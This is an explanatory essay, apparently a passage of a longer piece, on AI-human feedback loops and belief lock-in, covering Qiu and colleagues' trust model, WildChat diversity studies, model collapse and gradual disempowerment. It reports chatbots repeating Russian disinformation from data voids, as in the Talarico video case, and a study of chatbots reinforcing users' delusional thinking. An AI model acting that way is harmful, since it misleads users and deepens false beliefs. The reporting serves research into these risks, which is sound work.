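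*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this feedback loop can lead a whole population into lock-in, where people hold a belief so firmly that new evidence no longer changes it. The paper gives a clear mathematical model of how this could happen, but much weaker evidence that it is happening.

### One AI and 100 people

In the model, all residents want to know the same number, such as the average time a particular drive takes. Each day, every resident times the drive, with some random error, and updates a private average. Her overall belief combines this average with the chatbot's latest answer. The chatbot receives only these overall beliefs, so it can't separate what a resident observed from what it told her.

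Confidence is measured as precision, which doubles when someone has twice as many independent timings. The trust matrix $W$ records how much of one participant's stated confidence another accepts. The entry $w_{ij}$ is 0 if participant $i$ ignores participant $j$, 1 if $i$ finds $j$'s belief as trustworthy as its own, and in between if $i$ discounts it. For one AI (participant 1) and $N-1$ people, Qiu and colleagues fill in only the AI's row and column of the matrix:

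$$w_{1j}=\lambda_1 \quad\text{and}\quad w_{i1}=\lambda_2 \qquad \text{for } i,j=2,\dots,N.$$

Here $\lambda_1$ is the AI's trust in each person and $\lambda_2$ is each person's trust in the AI. The other entries are zero because people don't talk to one another. Overall confidence $q$ then follows

$$q_{t+1} = p_{t+1} + W q_t,$$

where $p$ is the confidence that comes from private timings.

Since $W$ multiplies the old confidence at every step, the outcome depends on its spectral radius, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. This is the factor by which repeated multiplication eventually makes the old confidence grow or shrink. For this matrix it is

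$$\rho(W)=\sqrt{(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2}.$$

Lock-in occurs when the spectral radius exceeds 1. With one AI and 100 people, $N$ is 101, so $100\lambda_1\lambda_2$ has to exceed 1, which happens when trust is just above 0.1 on both sides.

Suppose each of 100 residents has one unit of confidence, and trust is 0.11 on both sides. The chatbot accepts 0.11 units from each resident, or 11 in total. Each resident then accepts 0.11 of those 11 units, or 1.21. This is more than the one unit she started with, although nobody has timed another drive.

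| Trust on both sides | Units the chatbot collects | Units each resident gets back | Spectral radius | Units left after ten round trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 9 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.12 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.11 | 11 | 1.21 | 1.1 | 6.73 |

At 0.09 the loop is useful, because old evidence fades from it and beliefs approach the true time. Solving the equations shows that if only the residents take timings, each resident's estimate becomes as accurate as if she timed about 22 drives a day instead of one, because the chatbot passes on what the others found. She is underconfident, however, and claims only the confidence that about five drives a day would justify.

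At 0.11, confidence grows exponentially, while new timings add the same amount each day, so the earliest evidence outweighs all later evidence. Qiu and colleagues ran the model 15 times on each side of the threshold. The group's belief approached the truth when $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$ was 0.9, but every run settled on a false value when it was 1.1.

"False" here can mean very slightly wrong. The proof shows that the group has no chance of ending exactly on the true value, but in this example its frozen estimate would be about as accurate as the average of everybody's timings over three weeks. (The theorem refers to the private averages, which always approach the truth, but the proof concerns the overall beliefs.) The greater danger is that the group can't correct itself. If roadworks made the drive take 30 minutes instead of 20 for the first three weeks, the residents would settle on nearly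 29 minutes and keep believing it after the roadworks ended.

A real resident whose clock showed 20 minutes every morning would start to doubt a chatbot that kept saying 29. Qiu and colleagues extend the result to trust that changes slowly, but that trust still has to stay above the threshold. The threshold also depends on how the AI combines its users' beliefs. With a million users, lock-in would occur if each user's trust in the AI and the AI's trust in each user were just above 0.001. But if the AI divided a total trust of 1 among all its users, lock-in would require people to trust it more than their own observations, however many users it had. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to trust each member of a larger group less, and they don't estimate either kind of trust for a real chatbot.

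### What could break the loop

Competing chatbots help only if they learn from different people. At a trust of 0.11, if half the residents used one chatbot and half another, each resident would get back only about 0.6 units and neither group would lock in. If all 100 used both and both learned from everyone, each resident would get back 2.42 units, twice as many as with a single chatbot. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) presents variety as a remedy in its title, but different brands of chatbot wouldn't be enough if they all learned from the same people.

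Distrust also breaks the loop. A resident who ignores the chatbot avoids lock-in, but she also loses all the information her neighbours found. It would be better for her to discount only the evidence she had already counted.

In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models to answer yes-or-no questions using reports labelled either as new observations or as repetitions of earlier ones. After ordinary training on the correct probabilities, eight repetitions shifted a model's estimate by as much as the equivalent of a move from 50 to over 70 per cent. When the training also penalised any change after a repetition, the shift was equivalent to a move from 50 to about 52 or 53 per cent. The models still responded to new observations, so they hadn't learned to ignore all reports. But every report in these artificial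 problems came with a record of its origin, which a chatbot that reads the web usually lacks. Finding out where a claim came from is harder than discounting a repetition that is already labelled.

Qiu and colleagues also mention fact-checking and AI abilities that don't depend on human opinion. A chatbot that could read traffic sensors, for example, would have evidence of its own. In the model, even this wouldn't help a group above the threshold unless the participants also stopped counting old evidence again, because new evidence already arrives every day.

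### An authority that repeats the group

Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop with beliefs expressed in words. They gave 100 agents opinions from Reddit's r/changemyview on four topics, such as whether population decline is good for young people. In each round, the agents consulted an "authority" that formed its view from their statements, and then they updated their own views. The agents and the authority ran on GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model.

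On all four topics, the agents' opinions became more alike and ended near 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale between two extreme positions. One topic was whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring after a second cancer diagnosis. The agents were divided on this at first, with an average near 0.5, but after 200 rounds almost all were close to 0.9.

The instructions may have caused much of this. The prompt described the authority as having expertise and required agents to "take a unambiguous stance", which discouraged them from settling on a middle position. The model's own leaning may also have contributed. In the published transcripts, the authority defends Ginsburg's decision even to an agent who thinks her pride ruined her legacy. Qiu and colleagues could test for these causes by using an authority that never sees the agents' opinions. If the group still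 ended up at 0.9, feedback wouldn't be the cause.

The agents also received no new evidence after they converged, so the simulation shows agreement but doesn't test lock-in. De Marzo and colleagues came closer to testing it, since their populations sometimes kept an opinion after the agents that had pushed for it were gone.

### A year of chatbot conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about real people in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a public website, starting in April 2023. They removed 97,809 conversations, most of which looked automated. A language model listed the concepts in the remaining conversations, and software arranged the concepts in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broader groups towards the root. The main analysis used the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely related to morality,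 politics or religion.

They measured the diversity of the concepts in people's own messages as

$$D = 1-\frac{\log \mathbb{E}\big[\,|T|/|T_{uv}|\,\big]}{\log |T|},$$

where $|T|$ is the number of concepts in the tree and $|T_{uv}|$ is the size of the smallest group that contains two randomly chosen concepts, $u$ and $v$. If the tree has 10,000 concepts and every pair shares a group of 100, $D$ is 0.5. If the pairs have nothing in common except the root, it is 1.

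Diversity fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. The more important test was whether diversity fell faster after the models were updated with more recent human data, as it should if the feedback loop is real. Qiu and colleagues fitted a curve on each side of three update dates and found that the trend turned downwards at all three. Their abstract mentions "sudden but sustained drops", but this test detects a bend in the trend, which is a weaker finding than a sudden drop.

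They also followed the most active 1 per cent of users individually, controlling for language, date and other differences. Diversity fell with each update on all six measures, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. On those two, an update lowered diversity by a small amount, about a seventh of the standard deviation left unexplained by the other factors. The decline on the main measure was not quite significant ($p = 0.07$).

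Something other than feedback could have caused the declines. An updated model may be better at certain tasks and so attract different requests. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports that information gathering fell from 22.7 to 11.3 per cent of WildChat use. A gradual shift like this is unlikely to produce a bend in the trend on a particular date, but several such shifts together might look like one. Qiu and colleagues call their results early-stage evidence and say they don't yet know what caused the declines.

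This measure also tracks the concepts people mention, not the beliefs they hold. People who ask for help defending the death penalty and people who ask for help attacking it both mention the death penalty. If everyone talked about fewer subjects but disagreed about them more, the measure would show a loss of diversity. An AI company could run a much better test by giving some randomly chosen users an update later than others and asking both groups for their opinions before and after.

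### Are people becoming more alike?

*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026), a later study of chatbot logs, examined how 7,955 WildChat users phrased their requests. It isn't a replication, because it measured phrasing rather than opinion. Each person settled on a few habitual phrasings, usually within five conversations, but these habits differed between people and grew no more alike with experience. Among 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, phrasing became more varied again after the switch, so a new model can also prompt people to try new phrasings.

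*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) analysed ChatGPT histories donated by 300 people. Between May 2024 and mid-2025, the Shannon diversity of each person's topics rose from about 1.0 to 1.7, which is like going from fewer than three equally common topics to more than five. People could still be converging, since they can all branch out into the same new topics.

More worryingly, the share of conversations in the same histories in which people followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions rose from about 11 to almost 50 per cent over the whole period. Karnam and colleagues counted giving details that ChatGPT had asked for as following a suggestion, so the increase is partly due to ChatGPT asking more questions. Still, if millions of people let one model suggest what to discuss next, their conversations could become more alike even though each person discusses a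 wider range of topics.

*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) reviews earlier writing experiments in which ChatGPT made individual stories more creative but the stories as a group less diverse. A writer who compares her draft with her previous one sees the improvement but not the loss of diversity across the group. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026), a mathematical study, finds that shared models can reduce diversity to very low levels, while personalised models can preserve it.

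Personalisation creates a different risk, because each user may get her own views back. In Qiu and colleagues' model, lock-in between one person and one AI requires $\lambda_1\lambda_2$ to exceed 1, so at least one side must trust the other more than itself. Some people may meet this demanding condition. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, studied chat logs from people who had shown delusional thinking. A model in which the person and the chatbot influenced each other fitted the logs much better than one in which the person was the main driver. The chatbot's earlier messages also strongly influenced its later ones. This is the most direct evidence of a feedback loop, and such a loop needs no retraining because the conversation itself carries the influence forward. But these people were selected because they had shown delusional thinking, so their logs can't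 show how often ordinary users get caught in such a loop.

### When AI output becomes AI input

Models are trained on text that people publish, some of which was written by models. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that AI generates about 9 per cent of American news articles wholly or partly. Models trained on other models' output can deteriorate, which researchers call model collapse. Suppose one text in 100 mentions an unusual objection to a proposed bypass. If a developer trains a model on 100 texts chosen at random, there is a 37 per cent chance that none contains the objection ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$). The model is then unlikely to write about it, and a later model trained only on the first one's output is unlikely to recover it. People who still hold the objection can reintroduce it if they keep writing about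 it and developers keep including their texts.

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026) adds an AI to the DeGroot model, in which people average one another's opinions. When retraining updates the AI quickly, its answers follow what people currently believe, and giving those answers back to people reinforces their existing errors. Slower updating would give people time to correct a mistake before the AI repeated it, but would also keep outdated answers in circulation longer.

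Chatbots that search the web can pick up a false claim within hours, without any retraining. This lets propagandists reach people who would never visit their websites. The Pravda network consists of nearly 300 pro-Kremlin websites posing as news outlets, according to the Italian outlet Decode39. In a March 2025 audit, NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, found that the ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network. NewsGuard asked them whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Donald Trump, a story based on a staged video. Four of the ten answered that they had and cited Pravda articles, according to the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media.

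These audits show that false claims can spread by this route, but not how often people encounter them. Few people would ask about a burned effigy unless they had already heard the story. The same caution applies to NewsGuard's finding in January 2026 that 11 leading tools repeated false claims more than 28 per cent of the time. That figure is the failure rate on false claims about controversial news, not the share of all answers that were wrong.

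A video about James Talarico, then the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, shows how quickly this can happen. It appeared on 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began. In it, a man claiming to be a former student of Talarico's falsely accused him of misconduct. More than 850,000 people watched the video in the first day, before X suspended the account that had posted it. Graphika and other researchers linked it to Storm-1516, the Russian campaign behind the stories about Zelenskyy. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026), published on 21 October, reported that the real former student had said the man in the video wasn't him.

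By the morning after the video appeared, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the claim. The Council on Foreign Relations, drawing on NewsGuard's tests, adds that the sources AI Overview cited didn't mention the matter. It attributes the failure to a data void, a gap in reliable information about something new. On the first day, the only detailed material about the accusation came from the people spreading it. Search engines have the same problem, but they list websites that readers can judge for themselves, while a chatbot turns whatever it finds into one confident answer.

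It is unclear whether Storm-1516 meant to reach the chatbots or just benefited from them. The 850,000 figure counts views of the video, so it doesn't show how many people saw the AI answers. The episode covers only half of the loop. To complete it, people would have to post the chatbots' answers as confirmation, and other tools would have to find those posts. That would be easy, since a screenshot of Google's answer looks more trustworthy than an anonymous account. The Council on Foreign Relations wants chatbots to warn users when information is limited or thinly sourced. Such a warning would have helped here, and chatbots could give it before anyone knew whether the claim was true.

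### Relying on AI for knowledge

People could also lose influence over what their society believes without any false claim or sudden event. In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues named the general argument "gradual disempowerment". They argue that institutions serve people partly because they need people's work, votes and attention. As AI replaces more of these contributions, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, even if no AI system seizes power.

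Marchal and colleagues at Google apply a related argument to knowledge. Nobody can check everything, so everyone depends on scientists, journalists and teachers. People already ask AI systems to find and summarise what these experts know. The researchers expect future systems to act as "epistemic agents", which pursue questions without continuous human input and change the information that others rely on. Such an agent might run experiments, write the news or decide which records remain easy to find. If AI produces more than people can review, people could stop checking it and lose the skills they would need to start again.

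*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) uses the term "belief offloading" for letting an AI form one's beliefs, deliberately or not. For example, someone might ask a chatbot which side of a housing policy debate is right and adopt its answer, rather than ask for the arguments and weigh them. If millions of people do this, a company that updates its model could shift many of their opinions in the same direction at once.

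People have always relied on sources they can't check, so depending on AI may not in itself reduce their agency. Most of us believe that the Earth is billions of years old without having measured the age of a rock, and this hasn't made us powerless. But human experts compete, criticise one another and can lose their reputations, and outsiders can train to join them. Dependence on AI becomes more dangerous if those checks weaken, for example if one model writes the research, reviews it and explains it to the public.

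Another objection is that AI may make people better informed. It can give a tenant legal advice she couldn't otherwise afford, or explain a medical study in her own language. Marchal and colleagues agree that reliable systems could improve both individual judgement and collective decisions. They also say their forecast depends on how capable AI becomes and how much autonomy people give it. Their argument is therefore a reason to watch for particular changes, such as fewer people being able to check an AI's work, but it doesn't show that society is already losing control of its knowledge.

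Their first remedies apply to the AI systems. An AI that people rely on for knowledge should demonstrate its competence, make claims that others can test and be honest about what it knows. Technical records of provenance would supply what Huang and colleagues' models needed. In the Talarico case, Google's and Microsoft's tools would have failed the requirement to make testable claims, because a reader who checked AI Overview's sources would have found nothing about the accusation.

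Marchal and colleagues also propose "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect people's resilience. A school might teach pupils to research a question without AI, or a newspaper might keep enough reporters to investigate a claim before any chatbot could summarise it. Both cost money and may look wasteful while the AI gives good answers. A council could ask a chatbot, for almost nothing, how long the drive across town takes, but it would still need to pay somebody to time the drive now and then and to keep those timings separate from what the chatbot had told people.
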